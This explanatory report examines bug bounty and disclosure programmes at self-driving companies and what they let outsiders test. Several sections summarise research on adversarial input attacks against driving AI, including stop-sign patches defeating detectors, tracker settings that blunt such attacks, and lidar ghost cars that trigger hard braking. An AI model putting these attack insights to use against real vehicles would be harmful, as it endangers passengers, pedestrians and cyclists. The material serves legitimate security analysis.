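# Private bug bounty programmes for self-driving systems: invited researchers, access and the limits of outside testing

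## What a private bug bounty is, and what there is to test in a self-driving car

A bug bounty is an organisation's offer to pay outsiders for finding and reporting flaws in its systems. In a private bug bounty, the offer goes only to researchers the organisation invites, often under a confidentiality agreement. The browser company Netscape pioneered bug bounties in 1995 (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023, *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*), and Google, Apple and the US Department of Defense now run programmes. A self-driving car contains plenty of ordinary software, to which the practice carries over with little change. Bug bounties are much less suited to the driving stack, the software that senses the road, predicts what others will do, plans a path and controls the car.

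### From report to payment

A programme first defines its scope, the list of systems and kinds of flaw that researchers may test and be paid for. Akgul and colleagues surveyed 159 bug hunters and found that scope was the main difference between programmes. A researcher who finds a flaw within scope sends in a report, usually with a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real. Company staff, or a commercial platform working for them, then triage the report by checking whether it is valid, whether someone else has already reported the flaw, and how severe the flaw is.

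*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (July 2026) describes how a company should handle a reported flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote this guidance with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The company should answer the researcher within a set time, such as two to three business days, then develop a fix, let the researcher check it, and look for other flaws of the same class. Company and researcher agree on a disclosure date, and the company publishes the details under a CVE identifier, the standard reference number for a publicly known vulnerability. Payment usually goes only to the first person to report a flaw, and it usually rises with severity. The UK Ministry of Defence measures severity in its bounties with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a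 standard scale, according to Defence Digital's *Meet the hackers* (2022).

A bug bounty is easy to confuse with a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out where the public can send reports and what testing the organisation allows, and need not involve money. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, a 2020 order to US federal agencies, made such policies compulsory and left bounties optional. CISA noted that payment may attract people who would not otherwise look, but may also bring in more poor reports. The directive also barred agencies from limiting testing under these policies to vetted, registered people. A company can run an open disclosure policy alongside a private bounty.

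In a penetration test, the organisation hires specialists to pursue an agreed goal within a particular part of a system and deliver a report and a full risk assessment. Employees on an internal red team do similar attacking work. Both groups can report what they tested, whereas a bounty hunter normally reports only the flaws.

Bounties differ in who may take part. Anyone may join a public programme under its published rules. Anyone may apply to a registered programme, but the company must approve each researcher, and sometimes each vehicle, before testing begins. A private programme is open by invitation only. Platforms use different labels for these types. Intigriti's *Program confidentiality levels* uses "application" for the registered type described here, and "registered" for programmes open to every account holder on the platform.

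Private programmes are also hard to detect from outside. HackerOne's rules require reports to a private programme to stay confidential and bar researchers from discussing the vulnerabilities they find (*Private vs. Public Programs*). Schneier (2020), in *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence*, quoted reporting by the trade outlet CSO Online that platforms' confidentiality agreements prohibit researchers from even mentioning that a private bounty exists. The absence of any public trace of a private programme at a self-driving company is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't have one.

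### The parts of the car

A self-driving car's sensors typically include cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), a satellite positioning receiver and an inertial unit that measures acceleration and rotation. In their survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe the AI components that come next. Perception turns sensor data into objects, lanes and traffic lights, and tracks the objects over time. Localisation works out where the car is, often using a detailed map. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, and planning chooses a trajectory that is safe and obeys the traffic rules. Control then converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

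For a tester, the main difference between these parts is how to reach them. The sensors face the street, so anybody with a printed sheet or a laser can try to disturb them. An outsider can influence prediction and planning indirectly, by manipulating what the sensors pick up or by driving another car oddly. Feeding them data directly requires access to the onboard computers. Shen and colleagues cite research on stacks whose modules exchange messages through the Robot Operating System, a common robotics framework. An attacker who takes over one module in such a stack can alter the messages that reach the others, and the altered messages can describe things that are physically impossible on the road.

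Much of the system is outside the car. Map updates usually arrive over the air. When a Waymo car detects roadworks, it updates its map and shares the change with the operations centre and the rest of the fleet. Remote staff may step in after a driverless car has stopped in a safe state, and Shen and colleagues note that a hijacked remote-control channel would be directly dangerous. They found no studies of the map-update or remote-control channels in the research they surveyed. The service also uses servers and phone apps for bookings, accounts, payments and dispatch, which resemble those of any other transport company.

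Some cars instead use an end-to-end system, in which a single model turns sensor data into control commands. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists end-to-end driving beside the usual modules, and one of its examples is openpilot, a driver-assistance system for consumer cars. Shen and colleagues' 2022 description of such designs as demonstrations only is therefore out of date. A tester working on an end-to-end system has fewer intermediate results to inspect and may find it harder to tell where an error began.

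### Three kinds of flaw

A *software vulnerability* lets an attacker run code, read data or gain control of a computer. For example, an error in the booking server might let one passenger read another's trip history. An *input attack* causes the driving stack to make a mistake by changing what the sensors receive, without breaking into any computer. A printed patch on a stop sign, for instance, can make the camera system miss the sign. A *driving failure* is unsafe behaviour in ordinary traffic with no attacker. In heavy rain, for example, the stack might misjudge a cyclist's position and the car might pull across the cyclist's path.

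A self-driving car can fail because an error that is harmless by itself sets off others in later stages of the stack. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) separates errors that arise within a stage from errors that an earlier stage triggers. A reliability estimate that ignores how errors spread between stages may understate the risk of the whole system failing.

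An input attack and a driving failure can look the same in the car's data. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a newer survey of sensor attacks on cars, drones and ground robots, describes work in which objects at selected positions made a planner brake or take a detour unnecessarily. This is an input attack if a prankster puts the objects there, but a driving failure if a removal firm leaves them behind, and the remedy is probably the same in both cases.

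Ordinary bounty rules were developed for software vulnerabilities. The US standards body NIST defines a bug bounty as payment for reporting errors that "might allow for security exploitation or vulnerabilities", a definition that CISA and its partners repeat in their guidance. Under a scope built on that definition, the cyclist report is invalid because a driving failure involves no exploit, even though the report may describe the most dangerous flaw of the three. Widening the scope would not be enough, because every driving system makes some mistakes, and one video of a bad turn does not show whether the researcher has found a new defect or an instance of an error rate the company already knows. The company also needs a threshold for deciding which driving mistakes qualify, which ordinary bounty rules do not supply.

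Input attacks are harder to prove than software vulnerabilities, though they seem a better fit for a bug bounty because they involve an attacker. A software vulnerability can usually be reproduced on another copy of the same version, while a patch on a road sign may fool a camera at noon but not at dusk, or fool one camera and not another. Researchers are also usually expected to stop early. CISA and its partners advise limiting exploitation to the minimum that confirms the flaw, and prohibiting anything that attempts to harm users. A researcher can confirm a database flaw by reading a single record, but stopping early with a car may show only that a detector failed. Showing more may require staging a near-collision.

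Input attacks are also hard to score and to fix. A CVSS score estimates technical impact and the likelihood of exploitation, but it is unclear how to score a printed patch that matters at 10 miles per hour and not at 30. If two researchers print different patterns that defeat the same detector, triage staff have to decide whether to count one flaw or two. Retraining the detector may stop both patterns, one, or neither. Shen and colleagues observe that making a model more robust generally lowers an attacker's success rate but cannot eliminate the weakness, and none of the defences they surveyed aimed at outright prevention. For many input attacks, the company therefore has no clear point at which to mark the report as fixed.

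### From a wrong detection to a dangerous movement

The hardest part of judging these reports is that an error in one AI component may not change how the car moves. A 2022 survey by Shen and colleagues focused on this gap. It covered 53 papers, of which 48 presented new attacks and 8 presented effective defences. More than 86 per cent of the work targeted perception, and none targeted prediction or planning. Only 25.4 per cent tested the effect on the behaviour of a whole vehicle, real or simulated. For camera object detection, the most studied component, the share was 7.4 per cent. Cost was part of the reason, since a suitable research car cost about $250,000. By contrast, every attack study in a comparable survey of drone security had tested the complete system.

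Shen and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks that hide a stop sign from a camera detector. They simulated each attack against a full pipeline of detection, tracking, planning and control, using 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 miles per hour, three kinds of light and three kinds of weather. Against the detector alone, the attacks worked about as well as their inventors had reported, and one of them, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in more than 90 per cent of frames within ten metres. Against the full pipeline, however, ShapeShifter made the simulated car cross the stop line only at 10 miles per hour, and the other two attacks never did.

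Most of this is due to the tracker. It had picked up the sign from further away, where the attacks were weaker, and it keeps an object on its list through a run of missed frames. Only at the lowest speed did the car spend enough frames near the sign for the tracker to delete it. A high success rate per frame can therefore mislead. Suppose a tracker drops an object after *k* missed frames in a row, and an attack hides the object in any one frame with probability *p*. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding it in all of a given run of *k* frames would be *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, which is about 4 per cent when *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 30. Real frames are not independent, because a patch that works from one angle will often work from the next, so the figure is only an illustration. But Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that even a 98 per cent success rate against a detector can be too low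 to affect tracking.

The pipeline used tracker settings recommended in the research literature, and a company's own tracker may drop objects sooner or later. The simulator was a reasonable stand-in for the road, at least for ShapeShifter. Across 20 real drives, detection results in the simulator and on the road had an average correlation of 0.75.

Later surveys suggest that the shortage of whole-vehicle testing has persisted. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers that met their standard for a system-level attack, one that manipulates the car's surroundings and makes the vehicle as a whole violate its requirements. Zhang and colleagues examined 121 papers and found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors. Fusion matters because a camera may still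 pick up an object that an attacker has erased from the lidar data.

Zhang and colleagues add to the 2022 work by showing that later stages can also make an error worse. They traced each attack as a graph, with errors as points and the conditions for passing an error on as links. In one attack, laser pulses create a ghost car in the lidar data. The ghost must appear very close to force hard braking directly, which is difficult to achieve against modern sensors. A moving ghost at medium range is easier to produce. If it persists over enough frames, the tracker accepts it, the prediction module extends its path into that of the real car, and the planner brakes hard. In a separate experiment on recorded driving data, the team switched a nearby object's label from car to motorcycle. After half a second the tracker had discarded the object's history, which left the prediction module with almost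 no past motion to work from.

All of this concerns stacks with separate modules. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude end-to-end designs, which may have no distinct tracker to compensate for a missed detection, so we can't assume that either the damping or the amplification occurs in them.

A company can test whether a perception error changes how a car drives without repeating the attack on the road. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents a method that inserts six types of false perception output into a simulated vehicle and records the effect on its driving, regardless of what might have caused the error. Triage staff could similarly take a report of a fooled detector and replay the error in simulation across a range of speeds and scenes. The company would still have to decide in advance what it will pay for. Rewarding every fooled detector would mean paying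 for many errors that never affect the car's movement, but requiring proof of a dangerous movement would exclude most researchers who have neither a test vehicle nor a faithful simulator of the company's stack.

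## What self-driving companies let outsiders test

Companies that publish bounty rules mostly pay outsiders to break into computers, rather than to fool a detector or make a car move dangerously. Waymo excludes its cars from its reward programme, Tesla pays for attacks on the computer that runs its driving software, and General Motors (GM) had the invited researchers in its private programme test the radio and navigation system.

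Bug bounties were still rare among carmakers when Tesla began paying researchers in 2014, according to Fortune's *Tesla Offers Cybersecurity Experts a Bug Hunting Reward* (2019). GM opened a reporting channel in January 2016 but did not pay for reports. By July, Fiat Chrysler, which had earlier recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix their software, was also offering cash (Fortune, 2016). Commentators were already asking whether such programmes could extend to the driving software. New America's *Squashing Car Bugs*, an article on the Fiat Chrysler programme, mentioned crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, had failed to stop the car, but said it was unclear whether an outside researcher could have caught such a flaw.

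The United States still has no federal performance standards for self-driving cars, so developers largely decide for themselves when a car is safe enough to operate alone (Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026)). A researcher who reports a driving failure therefore has no federal standard to measure it against, and the company's own rules determine whether it counts as a flaw.

### Waymo

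Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, takes part in the Google and Alphabet Vulnerability Rewards Program, a public programme that has run since 2010. As the rules stood in February 2025, Google accepted reports on waymo.com, its subdomains and Waymo's apps in Apple's App Store. Rewards depend on the flaw and on how sensitive the affected site is. Google offered between $1,337 and $101,010 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code on a server. It listed a reward of $13,337 for a bug that exposes a user's saved address to a stranger on an ordinary Google service, an example close to the booking-server flaw described earlier. Google did not include waymo.com in its examples for any price tier, so the reward for a Waymo flaw is unclear.

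Waymo excludes research on its vehicles and on the Waymo Driver, its name for the driving stack, from the programme, according to its cybersecurity research page as of July 2026. It also warns riders and their guests that tampering with a car or trying to get round its security controls may lead to the end of the trip, loss of their account or legal action. Waymo doesn't mention people outside the car in that warning, but a researcher who tried an altered road sign on a passing Waymo would be doing so uninvited and with no prospect of payment.

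Google's general rules would probably exclude driving failures even if Waymo had not written its own exclusion. To qualify, a flaw should substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data, which an error such as misjudging a cyclist's position does not do. The programme also covers only websites, mobile apps and browser extensions.

Waymo's exclusion applies only to this reward programme. The company could still hire specialists or invite researchers to test its cars under separate contracts, but its page has no information on whether it does. Because the programme excludes the driving AI, Waymo's participation in a bug bounty is not evidence that outsiders test that AI.

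### Tesla

To join Tesla's research programme for its cars, a researcher must email the company for approval and register a particular vehicle, according to Tesla's *Product Security* page as of August 2026. Reports about vehicles go straight to Tesla, which pays rewards through the commercial platform Bugcrowd. Tesla promises not to sue researchers who follow its guidelines.

The guidelines confine research to the security mechanisms of the infotainment software, the gateway software, control units that Tesla developed itself, and Tesla's energy products. The infotainment system runs the central screen, and the gateway is a computer that passes messages between the car's internal networks. Control units (ECUs) are small computers that operate parts of the car, and several of them exchange commands over a shared wiring network called the CAN bus. An attacker who reaches the CAN bus may be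 able to influence how the car moves, so flaws that give access to it tend to earn high payments.

Those prices have risen a good deal since 2016, when Tesla paid at most $10,000. Bugcrowd's *NEW REWARDS section on the brief*, an undated notice to researchers that was online in June 2025, offered up to $100,000 for attacks on vehicles. It names the Autopilot computer at all four reward levels. In the table, "root" means the highest level of control over a computer.

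| Level | Reward | Findings that involve the Autopilot computer |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | $50,000–$100,000 | Running code on it remotely, or reaching it from the infotainment system |
| High | $20,000–$50,000 | Unrestricted root control that persists |
| Moderate | $10,000–$20,000 | Unrestricted root control through an ethernet or USB connection |
| Low | $500–$10,000 | A persistent foothold without special privileges |

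Tesla uses the name Autopilot for both its driving system and the computer that runs it, but its rewards cover only the computer. Every paid finding involving Autopilot is a way of getting code onto that computer, gaining control of it or maintaining access to it. The only item about how the system interprets the road is in the list of things Tesla will not pay for, which includes "confusing Autopilot by modifying the environment", for example by adding lines to the road.

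On a natural reading, the exclusion covers many input attacks, including a printed patch on a stop sign. Tesla's notice has no similar exclusion for driving failures. But the August 2026 guidelines let researchers investigate only the car's security mechanisms, and a bad turn in ordinary traffic does not involve defeating any of them. The reward table has no category for a report of such a turn.

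Some attacks would be borderline. Suppose an image placed in front of a camera triggered a memory error in the image-decoding software and let the attacker run code on the Autopilot computer. Tesla would probably treat this as remote code execution, even though the attack arrived through a sensor. If the image merely made the model detect a lane that wasn't there, the researcher would earn nothing. A researcher who gained control of the computer could presumably make the car drive badly, but under the notice the reward depends on the kind of control gained, regardless of what the driving model does next.

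Two other terms would make input attacks awkward to report even without the exclusion. Tesla may reduce a reward if an attack is unreliable or needs unusual conditions, as many sensor attacks do. Its guidelines also forbid researchers to compromise the vehicle's safety or expose others to an unsafe condition, so they can do little to demonstrate a dangerous movement with a real car.

The reward notice is older than the guidelines, and Tesla may have changed the amounts since. The guidelines still refer researchers to Bugcrowd for the list of excluded findings.

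### The General Motors private programme

GM's 2018 programme is the best-documented private bounty at a company that was also developing self-driving cars. It grew out of GM's unpaid 2016 reporting channel on HackerOne. In the channel's first two years, more than 500 researchers helped GM find more than 700 vulnerabilities. Gizmodo's *General Motors Is Expanding Its Bug Bounty Program* described one of them. A researcher had found a way round the data limits on the wi-fi hotspots in many GM cars, and GM fixed the flaw within days through the telecoms network, without touching the cars. Kevin Tierney, then GM's chief product security officer, said the company probably would not have looked for that flaw itself.

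In March 2018 GM announced that it would add a private, paid programme that summer and let the participants work in its own hacking lab. Tierney said GM chose infotainment as the first target partly because attackers often get into a car through that system. Three years earlier the researcher Samy Kamkar had shown how to locate cars, unlock them and start their engines remotely through OnStar, GM's connected-car service. Tierney also said that infotainment systems run on Linux and Android software, which many security researchers already know well.

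That second reason helps explain why companies might open the driving stack to outside testing later than other systems. Few people who hunt for flaws in Linux will have worked on a lidar tracker or a trajectory planner, so a company following Tierney's logic would start elsewhere. HackerOne's *How GM Works with Hackers to Enhance Their Security*, a marketing document, fits this reading. It praises Super Cruise, GM's hands-free driver-assistance system, as an example of the company's advanced technology, but names only infotainment as the bounty's initial focus.

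GM's president, Dan Ammann, gave more detail at a security conference in Detroit that August. In his prepared remarks, *Cybersecurity—the cornerstone of autonomous and connected vehicle safety* (Ammann, 2018), he said that GM would fly in a small group of skilled researchers who already knew its systems, show them the products and programs that carried bounties, and send them home with hardware so that they could continue their work.

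Reports differ on the size of the group. GM Authority, a news site that follows the company, relayed an Automotive News report that GM had picked ten people from the more than 500 in its disclosure programme and would pay them "large sums of money", but gave no amount. Szczesny (2018), covering the same conference in *Cybersecurity Threats Could Stifle Innovation*, wrote that GM would invite dozens. Ammann's script gives no number, but "small group" fits ten better than dozens. Both figures date from before the visit, so they show how many people GM was expected to invite and can't confirm how many came.

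The researchers travelled to GM's Technical Center in Warren, Michigan, in the autumn of 2018, where the company's internal red team taught them about its systems. Jeffrey Massimilla, GM's head of cybersecurity, discussed the programme at an engineering conference the next year and called it "an invitation-only private program" in an interview for Automotive Engineering's *WCX 2019*. The group was then testing an infotainment system with a connected radio, which GM's staff and outside contractors were also working on. Massimilla said the invited researchers were valuable for confirming that the system was secure. He expected to run further programmes on critical parts of GM's systems, perhaps with the same researchers or with new ones.

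None of these accounts gives the number of flaws the invited researchers found or the amount GM paid them. The 700 vulnerabilities often mentioned with the story came from the earlier, unpaid programme, not the private one.

One report, Tires and Parts' *General Motors to Offer Cash Payment to Hackers to Find Bugs*, lists the security of autonomous ride-sharing vehicles among the private programme's key focus areas. It explains that passengers alone in a driverless taxi could tamper with the car or extract data about earlier riders. If correct, this focus would be the most relevant fact in the GM episode, but the article is a second-hand account based on other outlets' reporting, and better evidence suggests otherwise.

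Ammann talked about autonomous vehicles at length in that speech and warned that a single cyber incident could delay them for a long time, but he didn't mention them when he discussed the bounty. He also named separate heads of cybersecurity for GM and for Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary, and Massimilla, on the GM side, spoke for the bounty. Gizmodo's account of the plan and Massimilla's account of the work both name infotainment. The most likely explanation is that somebody merged two themes of the speech. Even if the report were correct, the risks it describes are tampering and data theft by passengers. These are ordinary security problems, and looking for them would not have involved testing how the car drives. GM may have widened the scope in a later round, as Massimilla suggested it would, but no published account describes one.

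### Cruise and other companies that take reports

Cruise invited outsiders to report flaws in its applications, platforms and vehicles but did not pay for reports, according to its product security page as of April 2024. That page is now a historical record, since GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo pays for reports but excludes its cars. Neither arrangement gives a specialist a financial reason to spend weeks on a driving stack.

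Woven by Toyota, the carmaker's software and automated-driving subsidiary, accepts vulnerability reports about all its products. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, as it stood in July 2026, states that the company "does not conduct any bug bounty program". The statement makes no exception for private programmes, so taken at face value it rules them out at that date and is the only firm denial among these companies. The policy also excludes physical attacks and attacks that need physical access to a device. Woven presumably had break-ins and stolen equipment in mind, but a researcher would struggle to argue that the wording allows a test with an altered road sign. The flaws that Woven lists as welcome, such as cross-site scripting and faulty authentication, are mostly problems of websites and servers.

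The electric carmaker Lucid runs a disclosure programme on Bugcrowd that does not pay researchers or let them publish what they find. It had accepted 13 reports by September 2025. The programme's introduction mentions vulnerabilities in Lucid's "services" but not driver assistance. The 13 reports can't be compared directly with GM's 700, because GM is a much larger company whose count also covers suppliers and dealerships, and because nobody outside Lucid knows how many people looked for vulnerabilities.

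Rivian, another electric vehicle maker, does pay researchers, through a public bug bounty. In a policy online in April 2026, it encourages them to join and describes the aim as protecting its "connected ecosystem", which could mean anything from the phone app to the whole car. Rivian sets out the scope and reward levels separately, so it isn't clear from the policy alone whether the driver-assistance software is included.

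Aurora, which operates self-driving trucks in Texas, did not mention a bounty in a company interview about its security published in August 2025. Its chief information security officer, Brett Wahlin, focused on in-house measures. The truck's software does not let anybody steer, brake or accelerate it remotely. Remote staff can only make suggestions, which the software ignores if following them would be unsafe, and the truck pulls over if it detects a serious intrusion. Aurora says it works with outside security experts but does not explain on what terms. The interview was about defences, not testing arrangements, so the omission is very weak evidence that Aurora has no bounty.

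Even less information is available about Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi subsidiary. API Evangelist's *Zoox*, a third-party profile with data from October 2026, records that the company publishes a security.txt file with a contact. This short, standard website file tells researchers where to send reports, but its presence doesn't show which reports Zoox accepts or whether it pays for them. When Zoox began charging passengers in Las Vegas in August 2026, it also explained how it had decided that the car was ready, in the hope of building public trust. That explanation concerned the company's own testing and did not give outsiders permission to test.

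### Pwn2Own Automotive

The largest advertised prizes for attacking a car's driving computer come from Pwn2Own Automotive, a contest that the Zero Day Initiative holds in Tokyo each January. The Zero Day Initiative is a vulnerability-buying programme owned by the security company Trend Micro. Entrants prepare attacks in advance and try them on real products in front of the organisers. Tesla has been a target at Pwn2Own events since 2019, and the French security firm Synacktiv exploited Tesla's systems twice at the first automotive contest, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive Returns to Tokyo with Expanded Chargers and More* (2025).

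The contest is open to adults who meet the legal conditions, except employees of the organisers and of several companies involved, including Tesla. Under the rules for January 2026, the Zero Day Initiative offered $200,000 for running code on the Autopilot computer through an internal ethernet connection and $400,000 for doing so fully remotely. A remote attack that also gained unrestricted root control was worth $500,000, plus $50,000 if that control survived a restart. The first winner against an eligible Tesla target would also receive a car. Under its 2025 notice, Tesla's own programme paid $10,000 to $20,000 for root control of the same computer through ethernet. The contest pays more but carries some risk for entrants, who must travel to Tokyo and make the attack work within three attempts of ten minutes each.

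The contest offers prizes for Autopilot, but it tests the security of the software rather than how well it drives. A successful entry has to exploit a vulnerability to change "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that the attacker's own instructions run. An altered stop sign would not qualify, because the detector still runs the program its developers wrote, even though it returns a wrong answer. Entrants also attack a bench-top unit, a set of the car's electronics mounted on a table, rather than a car driving on a road.

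Nobody tried for the Autopilot prizes on stage in 2026. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, the results Childs (2026) published for the organisers, lists a record 73 entries and $1,047,000 in prizes for 76 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Most of the targets were chargers and aftermarket infotainment units. The only Tesla entry it lists came on the first of the three days, when Synacktiv combined two vulnerabilities to take over the infotainment system through its USB port and won $35,000, about 3 per cent of the prize money.

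The half a million dollars for an attack on the Autopilot computer may have gone unclaimed because the computer is secure. Researchers may instead have decided that months of work on an expensive target were too risky when an attack on a charger could earn $40,000 or more, or they may have had an attack and sold it elsewhere. The published results don't show which explanation is right, because they list only the attempts made at the contest, not how many people looked at Autopilot beforehand and gave up.

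Nvidia, whose chips and software many developers use in self-driving cars, has its own category at Pwn2Own Berlin, the organisers' general contest. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists that category alongside AI databases and coding agents, which suggests that the targets are general AI products, so the category is not evidence about Nvidia's driving platform.

### The programmes compared

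The table dates each set of rules by when it was online and each event by when it took place. "Driving AI" means the decisions of the driving stack, not the security of the computer that runs it.

| Programme | Who may take part | What is in scope | Does it pay? | Is the driving AI covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, through Google (February 2025 and July 2026) | Anyone | Waymo's websites and App Store apps | Yes | No; Waymo excludes its vehicles and the Waymo Driver by name |
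| Tesla (June 2025 and August 2026) | Approved researchers with registered cars, for vehicle research | Security of infotainment, gateway, Tesla-developed control units and energy products | Yes, up to $100,000 | No; code on the Autopilot computer is covered, but confusing Autopilot through its surroundings is excluded |
| GM private programme (2018–19) | Invited researchers, reportedly ten | Infotainment first | Yes, amounts unpublished | No sign of it |
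| Cruise (April 2024) | Anyone | Applications, platforms and vehicles | No | Vehicles included, driving decisions not mentioned |
| Woven by Toyota (July 2026) | Anyone except staff and suppliers' staff | All products and services, without physical attacks | No | Not mentioned |
| Lucid (September 2025) | Researchers on Bugcrowd | Lucid's services | No | Not mentioned |
| Rivian (April 2026) | Anyone, subject to sanctions rules | "Connected ecosystem" | Yes | Unclear |
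| Aurora (August 2025) | No programme described | None described | Unknown | Unknown |
| Zoox (October 2026) | A contact for reports | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pwn2Own Automotive (January 2026) | Adults who meet the contest rules | Tesla computers, infotainment units, chargers, operating systems | Yes, up to $500,000 before add-ons for Autopilot | No; prizes require running code |

Nuro, Wayve, Mobileye, Baidu and Pony.ai are missing from the comparison, and nothing in it supports a conclusion about their programmes.

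### Whether private bounties test driving AI

There is good evidence that at least one carmaker, Tesla, pays outsiders through a registered programme to attack the computer that runs its driving AI. No programme in the table provides evidence that self-driving companies privately pay invited researchers to find situations in which the AI drives badly. GM's programme was private and paid, but its known work was on infotainment. Tesla's programme covers the computer but not the driving decisions it makes.

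Such testing could still be going on unseen. Confidentiality terms can prevent participants from mentioning a private programme, and a company that excludes its cars from a public programme may be willing to open them to a few people it trusts. Massimilla said in 2019 that GM would extend its programme to other critical systems. We know about the GM programme chiefly because GM publicised it at a conference and in the press. Other companies may have kept theirs private, and we can't estimate how many from the ones that have spoken publicly.

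This argument leaves the question open, but it doesn't make private testing of driving AI likely. A company can also buy outside scrutiny of its driving stack in other ways, such as hiring specialist testers. GM was already using contractors alongside its invited researchers. For Woven by Toyota, the published denial is direct evidence against a private bounty of any kind.

Someone who hears that a company's self-driving system has been through a private bounty should therefore check what the bounty covered. GM's private programme in 2018 covered a radio and a navigation screen, and Tesla's reward table uses "Autopilot" as the name of a computer.

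## Choosing between an open and an invited programme

In March 2016, three-quarters of the roughly 500 bug bounty programmes on HackerOne were private, according to Hackett's *Uber Wants to Be Hacked* (2016). A self-driving company might make its programme private for five reasons: tests on public roads can hurt people, some flaws take a long time to fix, outsiders might learn secrets, test vehicles are scarce, and sorting reports is expensive. Only the last reason comes from companies' own explanations for limiting participation, and those companies make software and AI models, not cars. The other four are inferences from published rules and from how self-driving cars work. Each reason applies more to some parts of the service than to others, so a company can open its programme for some parts and keep it private for the rest.

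### Danger on public roads

A researcher who tapes a printed pattern to a stop sign at a busy junction might injure someone, while one who probes a booking website from home is unlikely to. Paying only for the first report of a flaw encourages researchers to hurry, and paying more for proof of a dangerous vehicle movement gives them a reason to stage one. Tesla forbids its researchers to expose others to unsafe conditions, but the case for a closed programme is an inference from that rule.

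Restricting a programme to invited researchers is a poor way to prevent dangerous road tests, because an invited researcher can cause a crash at a junction as easily as a stranger can. The danger depends on where the test takes place, so a company could let anyone take part but pay only for results from simulation or recorded sensor data, and reject any report that relies on a test in traffic. People can try attacks on passing cars whether or not a bounty exists, and an open programme at least offers them a safer way to earn money from the same idea.

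Such a rule is hard to enforce among strangers, though. The company may not learn that an anonymous participant has broken it until it receives the video, whereas it can supervise a small group at its own site. The danger is a good reason to approve and supervise researchers whenever a test involves a moving car, but it doesn't justify keeping people out of a simulator.

### Slow fixes and copied flaws

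A weakness in a perception model could take much longer to fix than the few days GM needed for its wi-fi hotspot flaw, since the developer has to retrain the model, check that the new version doesn't drive worse in other situations, and release it to the fleet. Until then, every car running that software has the weakness, and if someone publishes a sign pattern that fools the model, anyone with a printer can use it against those cars.

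*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which honest and malicious hackers race to find severe flaws in a vendor's software, and only the first to find a flaw gains from it. A bounty makes it more likely that an honest hacker wins. It also gives the vendor control over when the details come out, because the vendor pays only for private reports. That control matters more when triage is congested or fixes are slow to reach users, and matters little when a fix is almost instant. The model is general and uses no data from cars, but a driving stack seems to fit the case of slow fixes well.

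The best reply to this argument for closing a programme comes from the same model. The vendor gains control by making payment conditional on private reporting, and a public programme can set that condition too. Closing the programme mainly reduces the number of people looking for flaws, including honest people who might have found one before an attacker did. Gal-Or and colleagues also note that controlled disclosure leaves users exposed without their knowledge while the vendor works on a slow fix. With a self-driving car, the people unknowingly exposed include pedestrians and cyclists who never chose to use the product.

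Secrecy is also becoming less reliable. In November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic shortened the time it gives other organisations before it publishes flaws it has found in their software, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The change applies to reports made from January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that when one AI model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and the company reports seeing more of these rediscoveries.

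Suppose a fix takes six months. If somebody else has a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw each month, the chance that it stays secret throughout is 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 74 per cent. If the monthly chance is 20 per cent, the flaw has a 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26 per cent, chance of staying secret. These rates are illustrative, and the true rate for a driving model is probably lower than for ordinary software because few outsiders can run the model. Anthropic makes an exception for software that is hard to deploy, such as critical infrastructure, and will agree a different timetable with the vendor.

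While it works on a fix, a robotaxi operator can also keep cars away from a route or take them off the road, because it runs its own fleet. A carmaker can't easily do this with cars it has sold. When a fix is slow, either company has more reason to know who holds the details of a flaw than to keep the number of testers small. A registered programme lets the company know who has those details while still allowing anyone to apply.

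### Protecting code, models and maps

The case for secrecy depends on how much an attacker can already learn without an invitation.

A robotaxi passenger can see how the car brakes, which gaps it accepts and what it shows on the cabin screen, and may have the cabin to themselves for the whole trip. Someone on the pavement can see where the sensors are, film dozens of cars from one fleet handling the same junction, and watch what happens when a delivery van blocks the lane or a sign is partly covered. A person who buys a car with driver assistance can learn far more, because they can open its computers, record the messages between them and try to copy the software. Tesla assumes that owners will attempt this, and offers rewards for root control of the Autopilot computer. Robotaxis are generally not for sale, so their operators keep more hidden.

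In either case, outside researchers do not see the source code, the training data, most of the map or the tools that remote staff use. For a robotaxi, they usually do not see the model weights or the stack's internal settings either. Some of this information would be very useful to an attacker. In the stop-sign experiments, for example, an attacker who knew how many missed frames the tracker tolerated could have worked out how long a pattern had to hide the sign. With a copy of the model, the attacker could also try thousands of patterns on a computer instead of testing them one at a time on passing cars.

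Secrecy therefore makes an attack slower and more expensive to develop, but a single leak can end that benefit. Secrecy also does not prevent driving failures, such as a car misjudging cyclists in heavy rain.

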